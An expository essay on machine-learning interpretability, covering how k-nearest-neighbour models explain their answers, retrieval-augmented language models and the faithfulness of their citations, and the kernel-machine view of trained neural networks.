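These were random numbers with no structure, though, and real data are usually easier to search. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, for instance, and *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) finds that distances lose contrast more slowly when the dimensions depend on one another. Lakshman and colleagues started from the observation that searches over neural embeddings work well in practice, even though the embeddings have many dimensions.

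A loss of contrast isn't always harmful either. Noise that adds about the same amount to every distance shrinks the percentage differences between them but leaves their order intact. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) describes simulations in which the relative contrast went to zero but a point's nearest neighbour was still very probably the correct one, provided the real differences between points grew fast enough as dimensions were added.

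Predictions may also remain accurate when the choice of neighbours is arbitrary. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that k-NN classifiers remain reasonably accurate in high dimensions, whereas they would guess at random if distances lost all contrast. It also notes that all the points in a query's cluster may be at about the same distance from it. If they share a label, which of them comes first affects the explanation but not the prediction. The three photographs that the model displays may be an arbitrary pick from thousands that would have done equally well, so looking for some special resemblance between them and the query may be a waste of time.

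### Which features mattered?

Even a stable neighbour may not help a reader. Suppose a k-NN model classifies a patient as at risk, and the explanation is a list of three earlier patients, each with 800 laboratory values. The doctor would want to know which of the 800 mattered. For this reason, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, call the usual view of k-NN as self-explanatory "overly simplistic". They study how hard it is to explain its answers by features instead of examples.

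One kind of explanation is a *sufficient reason*, a set of features whose values guarantee the answer whatever the other features are. Another is a *counterfactual*, a changed input that gets a different answer. The nearest counterfactual is the one with the smallest change. For the query (2, 2), it lies just past (3.5, 3.5). Neither coordinate of the query is a sufficient reason by itself, since the answer turns blue if the other rises above 5.

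One of their examples has three features, each 0 or 1, and stores all eight combinations. Only 011, 101 and 111 are labelled positive. The input 000 is negative, and its third feature is a sufficient reason because no combination ending in 0 is positive. Its first two features together are also a sufficient reason, though neither is enough alone. So a sufficient reason can have no superfluous features and still not be the smallest. If there is a fast way to check whether a set of features is sufficient, it is easy to find one with no superfluous features by starting with all of them and removing each one that isn't needed for the set to remain sufficient. Finding the smallest may require comparing a very large number of sets.

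Barceló and colleagues measure difficulty by how computing time grows with the size of the problem. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and finding one would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. The table gives their results for a fixed odd k and three measures of distance. City-block distance adds up the differences between coordinates without squaring them, and Hamming distance counts the positions at which two lists of zeros and ones differ.

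| Task | Euclidean | City-block | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the nearest counterfactual | Fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Check whether given features suffice | Fast | Fast for k = 1, hard from k = 3 | Fast for k = 1, hard from k = 3 |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

(Strictly speaking, "NP-complete" applies to the yes-or-no version of the first task, which asks whether there is a counterfactual within a given distance.)

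Euclidean distance is easier because the points equally far from two stored examples form a straight line in two dimensions, like the one where the coordinates add up to 7, and a flat surface in higher dimensions. These surfaces cut the space into flat-sided pieces, and standard methods can find the closest point of such a piece. But the number of pieces to check grows very quickly with k. Barceló and colleagues show that some such growth is probably unavoidable for counterfactuals.

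The proof that the smallest sufficient set is hard to find translates another hard problem into a k-NN model. Given a map of towns and roads, that problem asks for the fewest towns such that every road has a chosen town at one or both ends. Each town becomes a feature and each road becomes a few stored examples, arranged so that a set of features guarantees the answer exactly when the corresponding towns cover every road. A fast way to find the smallest sufficient set for k-NN would therefore also solve the map problem quickly.

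Such proofs concern the worst possible data, and ordinary data may be much easier. Barceló and colleagues trained a k-NN model on black-and-white images of handwritten fours and nines, each with 784 pixels. The model classified one test image as a 4, and the nearest counterfactual made it a 9 by changing 13 pixels, at places where the shapes of the two digits differ. The researchers report that general-purpose solvers can find explanations for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points in under two minutes, though they discuss detailed results only for up to a thousand points. All of these tests used k = 1.

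k-NN is still understandable because its rule is simple, but the hardness results show that a person can know the whole rule and all the data and have no quick way to answer a reasonable question about one prediction.

### Putting the four questions to k-NN

k-NN does best at explaining a particular output. It can produce the examples that decided the vote, and they are the actual cause of the answer, not a story made up afterwards. For this to help, k has to be small and the examples readable, and in high dimensions a reader should remember that other examples might have served equally well.

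With nearest neighbours, it is easy to work out which changes to the stored data would change an output. For instance, deleting the nearest red examples one by one until blue has the majority turns a red answer blue. Changes to the query that would change the output are easy to picture in two dimensions, but finding them with hundreds of features requires a solver.

Knowing the rule lets us predict only in general terms what the model will do with new kinds of input. If a model that stores images of digits receives the letter B, it will output a digit, because its only labels are digits. That digit might well be 8, but we have to run the model to be sure. A letter may be farther from its nearest neighbours than digits usually are, so a large distance can be a warning sign, but the plain rule outputs a label however large the distance is.

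The general causes of k-NN's failures are clear. It is likely to go wrong near the boundary between labels, where it has few examples, where examples are mislabelled, and where its measure of distance leaves out something important. Finding the actual places requires looking at the data. A k-NN model that stored the pictures from the earlier basketball example and compared them by colour could also mistake a pumpkin for a basketball, and nobody would learn this from its one-sentence description. But after the mistake, a person could look up the stored basketballs that caused it and would probably see the problem at a glance.

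The description of k-NN therefore explains individual answers well but is much weaker as a summary of the model's overall behaviour. "It calls orange things basketballs" lets us predict that the model will call a pumpkin a basketball before anyone tries one, but it doesn't identify the pictures responsible. The overview *Interpretability in ML* similarly describes explanation by example as useful but unlikely to provide even most of what understanding requires.

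### Do similar examples help people?

Examples may suit the way people think. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) cites psychological research suggesting that people often make decisions by recalling a few items from memory. It also cites a review suggesting that people use simple rules for easy categories, but that comparison with remembered examples better describes how they handle hard ones.

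Participants in the *EUCA* (2021) user study intuitively understood explanations that used similar examples, and one remarked that people make decisions the same way when they compare pictures of birds. These explanations worked less well when the data were hard to read. Participants didn't want to read through other patients' health records, and one asked for a table with the important features highlighted. Barceló and colleagues make much the same complaint about neighbours with too many features.

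People may like an explanation without being able to use it. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) asked 149 people to predict whether an image classifier would label pictures as baseball or not. Everyone judged three sets of 20 pictures and learned the classifier's answer after each one. In the last two sets, some participants also saw the four images most similar to each picture, based on features from the classifier's neural network. In the final set, these participants predicted 14.3 of the 20 answers correctly on average, compared with 12.8 for those who saw no neighbours.

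The difference is statistically solid but less impressive than it looks. The classifier got 14 pictures right in every set, so a person who could recognise baseball could have scored 14 by assuming that the classifier was always right. Seeing the neighbours improved people's predictions on pictures whose neighbours mostly belonged to the class that the classifier chose, but made them worse on the others. People also became worse at recognising baseball themselves, with those shown neighbours right only 92% to 93% of the time in the last two sets, compared with about 98% for those without. The harm may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose many pictures whose neighbours were of the other class.

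However, this classifier passed the network's features to a method other than k-NN. The four neighbours came from a simplified two-dimensional map of those features and played no part in producing the answer. With a real k-NN model, anyone who sees the k neighbours and their labels can predict the answer perfectly by counting the labels. The experiment shows what can happen when examples that resemble the input are used to explain the answer of a model that didn't use them.

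It also matters which neighbours people see. In *PCNN* (2023), participants made a yes-or-no decision about a picture of a bird after seeing it with five similar pictures. The classifier had misclassified half of the 600 pictures in the pool. In one version, all five neighbours came from the species that the classifier considered most likely. In the other, each came from a different likely species, and people's decisions were more accurate. Five pictures of the predicted species can make even a wrong answer look plausible, because the viewer has no other species to compare. In plain k-NN, the neighbours are the closest points whatever their class, so they can include points from classes other than the predicted one, like the blue point at (2, 4).

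## Does a language model become clearer when it looks up stored text?

People can trace a k-NN model's answer to the stored examples that decided it. Several research groups have tried to give language models the same advantage. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). An ordinary language model draws only on its parameters and the preceding text. If it looked things up in a store of readable text instead, people might be able to check where an answer came from and correct it by editing the store. How well this works depends on what the network does with the text it finds.

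### Adding a vote from similar passages

The design closest to plain k-NN is the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. In *Generalization through Memorization* (2019), Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues built it on top of an already trained language model without changing that model's parameters.

They ran the network over a large collection of text. At every position they stored two things: the network's embedding of the text so far (1,024 numbers) and the word that came next. To continue a new text, kNN-LM computes its embedding and finds the 1,024 stored embeddings closest to it. Each of these neighbours votes for the word that followed it, with a weight of e^(−d), where d is the squared distance. A word's share of the total weight is its neighbour probability, p_kNN. The last step mixes this with the probability from the ordinary network, p_LM:

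p = λ·p_kNN + (1 − λ)·p_LM

Suppose the text so far is "*Oliver Twist* is a novel by Charles", and the search returns only three neighbours.

| Stored text | Next word | Squared distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author of *Bleak House* was Charles | Dickens | 1 | 0.37 |
| *Great Expectations*, a book by Charles | Dickens | 2 | 0.14 |
| The theory of evolution put forward by Charles | Darwin | 2 | 0.14 |

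"Dickens" gets 0.51 of a total weight of 0.65, so its neighbour probability is about 0.8. If the network alone gives "Dickens" a probability of 0.4 and λ is 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.

We can also calculate the effect of an edit. If someone deletes the Darwin entry and nothing takes its place, the neighbour probability rises to 1 and the final probability to 0.55. With λ at 0.25, the neighbours can raise a word's probability by at most 0.25 or lower it by at most a quarter of the probability the network gave it.

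Researchers usually score language models by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. On WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million words from Wikipedia, the lookup reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, a record in 2019. The best value of λ on this dataset was 0.25. In another test, a network trained on 100 million tokens that could look up 3 billion tokens reached 13.73, while a network trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17. These networks had 247 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards.

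### What the lookup leaves unexplained

The rule for kNN-LM is nearly as short as the one for k-NN. But at λ = 0.25, three quarters of the weight still goes to an ordinary neural network, and the neighbours' quarter also depends on that network, because it supplies the embeddings. The network's training, not a person, determined that a sentence about *Oliver Twist* should be closer to one about *Bleak House* than to one about evolution, and the distances come without an explanation.

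Khandelwal and colleagues chose their embedding by testing six internal states of the network's final layer. Perplexity on their validation text ranged from 16.06 to 17.14 depending on the state. They also tried a readable alternative, a model that predicts the next word from exact matches of the last few words. Adding it to the network improved perplexity by only about 0.2, compared with 1.9 for the neighbours. Nearly all the benefit therefore depended on a measure of similarity that people cannot read.

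Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found that the lookup helps at most partly because the store holds information the network has lost. They removed the store and trained a second output layer, with one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, that read the same internal state as the lookup. Mixing its predictions with the network's own recovered about 55% of kNN-LM's gain without retrieving anything. Much of the benefit seems to come from reading the network's internal state at two places instead of one. The store also contributes, since the results kept improving as it grew to its full size of about 150 million entries.

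Finding the exact nearest neighbours among so many entries is slow, so kNN-LM uses a faster search that sometimes misses them and only estimates the distances. Xu and colleagues were also surprised to find that an exact search made perplexity worse, raising it from 19.17 to 19.74. They suspect that the approximate search keeps the model from relying too closely on quirks of its training text. So "it finds the most similar passages" is not quite true of the version that works best, and it suggests the wrong reason for more than half of the improvement.

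An image classifier can base its whole decision on neighbours, the training pictures whose embeddings are closest to that of the new picture. In Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed in 2018, a trained network produces an embedding of the picture at each of its layers, and the method finds the neighbours at each one. It chooses the label they support best, and weak support is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. These neighbours cause the answer, unlike the baseball pictures that people saw in the experiment by Glasgow and colleagues. A viewer can inspect them all but still can't say why the network gave them similar embeddings.

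### When no single neighbour has the answer

The voting rule helps predict one kind of failure. Each neighbour votes separately on the next word, and the lookup never combines the contents of two neighbours. The method should therefore do poorly when an answer depends on combining facts from different places.

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested the effect of looking up neighbours on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It mostly helped a little with tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, but it lowered scores on most reasoning tasks, usually slightly. Llama 2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 14.8% to between 12% and 13.5%, depending on the text store, while many of the other drops were under one point.

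One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. Wikipedia contains both facts, in different paragraphs. The lookup returned actors from *Stargate SG-1* but did not narrow them down to those who had appeared in *Twin Peaks*. Geng and colleagues then changed the search so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. On questions that require combining facts from several articles, this doubled the score from 25 to 50 out of 100, which still left half of the marks unearned.

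### Letting the network read what it finds

A network that reads the retrieved text could in principle combine several passages. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, called RETRO. It divides a text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, a separate network with fixed weights computes an embedding, and the system retrieves the stored chunks with the closest embeddings, along with the 64 tokens that followed each one. The main network reads these passages through extra layers while it predicts the next chunk. With a database of nearly 2 trillion tokens, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on a standard collection of texts, despite having 25 times fewer parameters.

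In RETRO, the retrieved text is part of the network's input, so, unlike with kNN-LM, nobody can calculate the effect of deleting a passage without running the network again. RETRO also works with retrieval switched off, performing only slightly worse than an ordinary network of its size.

Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that RETRO both copies from the passages it retrieves and draws more general knowledge from them. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, rebuilt the system and found that nearly all of the improvement from retrieval came from copying. They sorted tokens by how many in a row, ending with the token itself, also appeared in a retrieved passage. When five in a row matched, the loss was 6% of the loss for tokens with no match. For tokens with no match, retrieval made predictions very slightly worse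 on balance.

Their version used about 2.5% as much data as the original, so a full-sized RETRO may do more than copy. But *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) also suggests copying, since RETRO's gain on a passage correlated more closely with the number of words the passage shared with the retrieved text than with the distance between their embeddings.

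When the last few words match a retrieved passage, RETRO continues as the passage does. RETRO learned this algorithm without anyone writing it. This short description is much more useful than the list of layers for predicting where retrieval will help. People could find the algorithm only by experiment, even though they had designed every part of the system and could read everything it retrieved.

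### Did the cited passage cause the answer?

Most people encounter retrieval when they use a chat model with a search tool. In this setup, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system finds passages and adds them to the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer with citations. The citations look like the neighbours of a k-NN model, but the chat model writes them the same way as the rest of its answer, and they aren't guaranteed to show where the answer came from.

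*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also helped to cause the statement. Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from memory, and then cites a retrieved page that happens to agree. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and a reader can't tell that it is unfaithful by checking the page.

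One way to test whether a model uses the passages it retrieves is to change them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had models answer questions from five retrieved passages. They then looked for a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and asked again. The model used the passages if it repeated the false value and its memory if it kept the original. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the passages usually decided the answer, and between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory.

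Claims from memory are hard to spot. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of them carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. Programs that check whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart.

The size of the edit also mattered. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, one model of 7 billion parameters answered from memory 4.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by more than a century. The model seems to rely more on its own memory when a passage is less plausible, and no reader can see that memory. About a quarter of the largest model's answers were more useful, giving both the passage's date and the date learned in training, and noting that the source looked wrong.

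A model's citation can also change when its answer stays the same. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" from that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

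On four sets of questions, planting four words in a passage that the model had not cited moved the citation for between 2.9% and 14.8% of claims. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding right answers were no more faithful, although the test could have missed a difference of less than about seven points. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported a higher figure, with up to 57% of citations unfaithful, but they tested a much larger model and did not measure how often it would cite the altered passage without the planted words. That control can matter a great deal. In one version of the test by Khan and Bhuyan, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited the same passage every time before they altered it, so the high rate does not show that the alteration attracted citations.

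A citation that moves in this way shows that the choice of source depends on surface wording, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have read about Heath Ledger in one passage and then cited another, so writing the answer and choosing the citation may be partly separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the process that chooses the citation inside a model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a relevant one-sentence document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values switched the citation on or off.

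The values at the word "Uganda" in the question were enough to do it, even though the question was identical in both runs. They seem to signal that the same name has appeared in the document. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites depends heavily on matching names, at least in these very simple cases.

Searching for matching text after a model has answered has a similar weakness. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds phrases in an answer from one of the institute's models that occur word for word in the trillions of tokens of that model's training data. It uses infini-gram, an index for quickly looking up phrases of any length. A long, unusual match is good evidence that the model was trained on the phrase. But the same words may occur in thousands of documents, and removing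 the displayed document from the training data might not change the answer.

### Moving facts out of the weights

All of these systems add a store of text to a network that has already learned many of the same facts, so deleting a passage from the store can leave its facts in the weights. Some newer designs try to prevent the network from learning those facts.

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) used a helper model to mark specific facts in the training text, such as Napoleon's date of birth. They stored each fact in a database as an entity, a relation and a value. The training loss ignored the value's tokens, so training did not directly reward the network for memorising them. The network learned instead to write a query such as "Napoleon, birth date". When the finished model, called an LMLM, writes a query,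 the system inserts the value from the best-matching entry and the model continues from there. A version with 382 million parameters wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the facts were right, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary network of the same size and 34.0% for one with 7 billion parameters.

An LMLM's queries are in plain words, so people can read both the queries and the results. They can also test whether an entry matters by deleting it. Raeesi and Roed (2026) ran 12,228 such tests in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*. After deleting a fact, they asked the model about it with lookups off and again with lookups on.

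With lookups off, the model produced the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time, so the weights held almost none of these facts. With lookups on, the effect of deletion depended on what else was in the database. Deletion cut the share of right answers from about 46% to under 1% on the original database, but only from about 33% to 14% on a database to which Raeesi and Roed had added near-duplicates. If someone deletes the entry for the capital of the United States, for example, an entry for the seat of its government may still supply "Washington, D.C." A person who knows the lookup rule could predict this and search for such entries first.

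These small models are also weak, and got more than half of the answers wrong even with the database intact. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy by giving up the readable query. Their model emits a special marker to look up a fact, and the network's internal state at that point serves as the query. Each entry is still a short piece of text linked to its source document. On a test of difficult factual questions, a model with 360 million parameters scored 21.2, while one with readable queries scored 5.6. Part of that difference may come from the entries, which can hold any short phrase and don't have to follow the entity, relation and value form. But Feldman and colleagues also tried queries written as ordinary questions, and those did worse too.

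When they switched the lookup off, the score on the difficult questions fell from 21.2 to 0.7. The score on a test of completing simple factual statements fell only from 47.4 to 27.4, so the weights still held many of the easier facts, or at least enough information to guess them.

DeepSeek's Engram, by contrast, has a readable query and unreadable entries. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a table of learned vectors inside a language model with 27 billion parameters. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers, and the network computes how strongly to use the vectors in those rows. Anyone can work out which rows "Alexander the Great" will use before the model runs. But the rows contain lists of numbers, and unrelated phrases may share a row.

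With the table switched off, the model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text it is given. Removing a part that the model has always had may also disrupt it in other ways. The results suggest that much of the model's factual knowledge is in the table, but nobody can correct a fact, such as a date, by finding and editing its row.

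| System | How it finds an entry | What the entry holds | What the entry settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | Distance between embeddings | The next word | A fixed share of the probability, often a quarter |
| RETRO | Distance between embeddings | A passage of text | Mostly the words that the network copies |
| Chat model with search | A separate search system | Passages of text | Usually the answer, but sometimes memory wins |
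| LMLM | A query in words | A short value in words | Nearly every fact it looks up |
| Co-LMLM | The network's internal state | A short phrase | Most difficult facts and fewer of the easy ones |
| Engram | A fixed formula applied to the last few tokens | Learned vectors | Much of the factual knowledge, in unreadable form |

*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) describes a model that stores newly added facts separately from its trained memories, so they take effect without retraining. Bochkov (2026), in *Beyond the Parameter Monolith*, found that storing, retrieving and using information are separate abilities, and a system can have one without the others. Distinguishing them helps to locate failures. Feldman and colleagues found that most of their model's mistakes on questions about obscure subjects came from retrieving the wrong entry, fewer from not looking anything up, and hardly any from misusing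 the right entry. A person can spot a wrong entry by reading it, but can't tell from it why the network's query retrieved it.

These designs are clearest about short facts, such as a date of birth, that a single entry can supply. The network still handles grammar, reasoning and the choice of what to say next, and it also controls whether the model looks something up. When Feldman and colleagues forced their model to consult the database before answering, its scores rose by as much as 9.3 points. The model had been failing to use entries that would have helped, and nothing in the database explains why.

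## Is a trained neural network a weighted sum over its training examples?

Training examples change an ordinary neural network's parameters, and the finished network runs without consulting those examples. Even so, Domingos (2020) proved in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that we can write such a network's output as a sum with one term for every training example. If people could read that sum, they could trace the network's answers to its training data much as they do with k-NN.

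### Kernel machines

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine compares a new input x with every training example xᵢ and computes

output = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b

People usually choose the kernel in advance, and training sets only the coefficients aᵢ and the constant b. A common kernel is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the two inputs. kNN-LM uses the same formula to weight its neighbours.

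Suppose the four stored points from the k-NN example have coefficients of 1 for red and −1 for blue, with b = 0. For the query (2, 2), the points contribute 0.37, −0.02, 0.01 and almost nothing, from nearest to farthest. The total is about 0.36, which is positive, so the answer is red. All four points contribute to the total, but the closest one determines the answer, so the explanation is as short as it would be for k-NN.

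### One training step, shared between two examples

A neural network doesn't compare its input with stored examples, so it isn't obvious how it could be a kernel machine. A model with one parameter shows where the sum comes from. Let f(x) = wx, with w starting at 0 and a learning rate (the factor that scales each training step) of 0.1. The two training examples are (1, 2) and (2, 2), so the model should output 2 for both x = 1 and x = 2. The loss is half the squared error, summed over the examples.

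At first the model outputs 0 for everything, which is 2 too low for both examples. Each example raises w by the learning rate times its error times its input. The increase is 0.2 for the first example and 0.4 for the second, so after one step w = 0.6 and the prediction at x = 3 is 1.8. We can divide this prediction between the examples.

| Example | Error | Push on w | Similarity to x = 3 | Share of the prediction |
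|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0.2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.6 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0.4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1.2 |

Each share is the learning rate times the error times the similarity, where the similarity of two inputs is their product. Later steps add more shares. In the second step the errors are 1.4 and 0.8, so the examples add 0.42 and 0.48, and the prediction rises to 2.7.

### Domingos's theorem

The same accounting works for any number of parameters and examples, as long as the output f(x) changes smoothly with the parameters θ. Domingos assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so that the parameters move along a smooth curve:

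dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

As the parameters move, the output for a fixed query x changes too. By the chain rule, we find its rate of change by multiplying its sensitivity to each parameter θⱼ by the speed of that parameter, and adding up the results:

df(x)/dt = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂θⱼ × dθⱼ/dt = −Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂θⱼ × ∂L/∂θⱼ

The total loss L is a sum of losses on single examples, and each of these depends on the parameters only through the network's output for that example. A second use of the chain rule therefore gives

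∂L/∂θⱼ = Σᵢ eᵢ × ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θⱼ

Here eᵢ is the slope of example i's loss as the output for that example rises. For half the squared error, it is the prediction minus the correct value. If we substitute this into the previous line and collect the terms that belong to each example, we get

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ eᵢ × K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂θⱼ × ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θⱼ

K is the tangent kernel, the dot product of the network's gradients at the two inputs. Two inputs are similar in this sense if changing the parameters to raise the output for one also raises the output for the other. Similar inputs need not be close together. Domingos notes that in a model of a sine wave, all the peaks are similar to one another.

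Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

final f(x) = initial f(x) − Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ × K(x, xᵢ) dt

To turn this into the form of a kernel machine, Domingos also adds up the tangent kernel by itself along the course of training. The result is the path kernel:

P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ K(x, xᵢ) dt

The coefficient aᵢ is then minus the average of eᵢ during training, with each moment weighted by the value of K(x, xᵢ) at the time, and the theorem reads

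final f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ × P(x, xᵢ) + initial f(x)

### When the kernel moves

For f(x) = wx, the similarity of two inputs never changes, because the gradient with respect to w is always x. In most models, the similarity changes as the weights change. For example, the gradient of f(x) = w²x is 2wx, so its tangent kernel is 4w² × x × x′, which depends on w. Training could not start from w = 0, where every gradient is zero, so this example starts at w = 0.5.

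With the same two examples, the model first predicts 0.25 and 0.5, which are 1.75 and 1.5 too low. The first example raises w by 0.175 and the second by 0.3, so w becomes 0.975. The similarity between x = 3 and the first example also rises, from 3 to 11.4.

Because the similarities grew while w was moving, the examples' shares computed from the starting similarities don't add up to the actual change in output. The model's output at x = 3 was 0.75 before the step. With starting similarities of 3 and 6, the shares are 0.525 and 0.9, which would bring the output to 2.175, but the actual output is 0.975² × 3 = 2.85. At a learning rate of 0.01, the discrepancy for one step falls from 0.68 to 0.007. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, showing that with steps of ordinary size, Domingos's formula has an error of the order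 of the sum of the squared step sizes.

Every similarity in this small model grows by the same factor, but training a real network can make some pairs of inputs more similar and others less similar, which is part of what researchers call feature learning.

### Infinitely wide networks

In one well-known case, the tangent kernel stays the same throughout training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied networks in which each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, and let the number of neurons in the hidden layers grow without limit. In this limit, the kernel is constant during training. It depends only on the number of layers, the simple function that each neuron applies and the spread of the starting parameters, and not on which random parameters the network started with.

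For example, if a network has one hidden layer of n neurons and its output is the sum of their contributions divided by √n, its tangent kernel is an average over those neurons. When n is huge, this average is almost the same for every random initialization. Training hardly changes it, because with so many neurons changing together, each needs to change only slightly. The division by √n is essential. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) points out that with the usual scaling, the kernel at the start of training grows without limit as the network gets wider.

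Jacot and colleagues' proof also assumes that each neuron's activation function is smooth and that the total push from training stays bounded. They show that the second assumption holds for squared-error training. Under these conditions, the network learns exactly as a kernel machine with a fixed, known kernel would, so the theory of kernel machines applies to it in full.

Real networks differ from this limit in important ways. Guo, He and Morel (2026) note in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that the best networks substantially outperform their own starting kernels. The infinitely wide network is easy to describe because training doesn't change its measure of similarity.

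### An exact sum for real networks

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for infinite width and infinitely small steps. A real training step computes the training examples' gradients once, at the start, and these determine how the parameters move. The query's gradient changes as the parameters move. Bell and colleagues therefore hold the examples' gradients fixed during each step and average the query's gradient over the path the parameters take.

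This fixes the w²x example. At x = 3 the gradient is 6w, which rises from 3 to 5.85 during the step and averages 4.425. The examples raised w by 0.175 and 0.3, and multiplying these by the average gradient gives their contributions, 0.77 and 1.33. Added to the starting output of 0.75, they give 2.85, the correct prediction.

Bell and colleagues need two further conditions to get a true kernel machine. The untrained network must give the same output for every input, so they set the last layer's weights to zero. The slope eᵢ must also stay constant during training. For classifiers, they keep it constant by treating the logarithm of each label's probability as the network's output. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, so its slope is always −1. For other losses, the method still gives an exact sum, but with a separate kernel machine for every training step.

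A drawback of the constant slope is that the kernel mixes how much two inputs resemble each other with how well the network has already learned one of them. Once the network is almost certain of an example's correct label, the logarithm of that probability hardly changes with the parameters, so the example's "similarity" to every input falls towards zero. Bell and colleagues saw something like this in a small test, where some examples near the boundaries between classes counted slightly more than the rest of their class. They suggest the network still got these examples wrong late in training.

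This calculation takes a lot of compute. For a small network that classified handwritten digits, Bell and colleagues saved the parameters at every training step and averaged the query's gradient over 200 points within each step. When they used a single point, as earlier methods did, the kernel's predictions no longer matched the network's. At 200 points per step, a run of 1,000 steps requires 200,000 sets of gradients for one query, plus those of every training example at every step.

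Most networks also train on random batches of examples, with update rules more complicated than plain gradient descent. Guo and colleagues extended Domingos's formula to several of these rules, including Adam, a widely used one that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Their formula approximates the network's average output over the random choice of batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. It doesn't cover networks that replace negative numbers with zero, because that function has a sharp corner at zero.

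### Does the sum make the weights readable?

Domingos argues that the theorem "greatly enhances the interpretability of deep network weights" because it shows that they are a sum of the training examples. In the one-step example, the weight of 0.6 is the sum of 0.2 from one training example and 0.4 from the other. People had long tried to explain a network's answers by finding training examples close to the input, and Domingos points out that the path kernel provides a way to measure that closeness.

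However, the theorem's coefficients aᵢ depend on the query, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed numbers. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark after the proof. Suppose a network gets a photograph of a cat badly wrong early in training and nearly right later. The coefficient is then large for a query that resembled the photograph early in training and small for one that resembled it only later. Courtois and colleagues call this dependence "difficult to interpret".

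If the coefficients can vary with the query, we can write any function as a weighted sum of similarities. For each query, we can choose one example whose similarity to the query isn't zero, set its coefficient to the desired output divided by that similarity, and set all the other coefficients to zero. So we learn nothing about a network from the fact that it can be written in this form. The theorem adds a particular way to calculate the terms.

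Domingos offers a version that avoids the varying coefficients, and so do Courtois and colleagues. In these versions, an example's share is its error times its similarity to the query, summed over training, as in the table above. This is a good reply to the complaint about coefficients, but the shares have their own weakness because they depend on the training history as well as the finished model.

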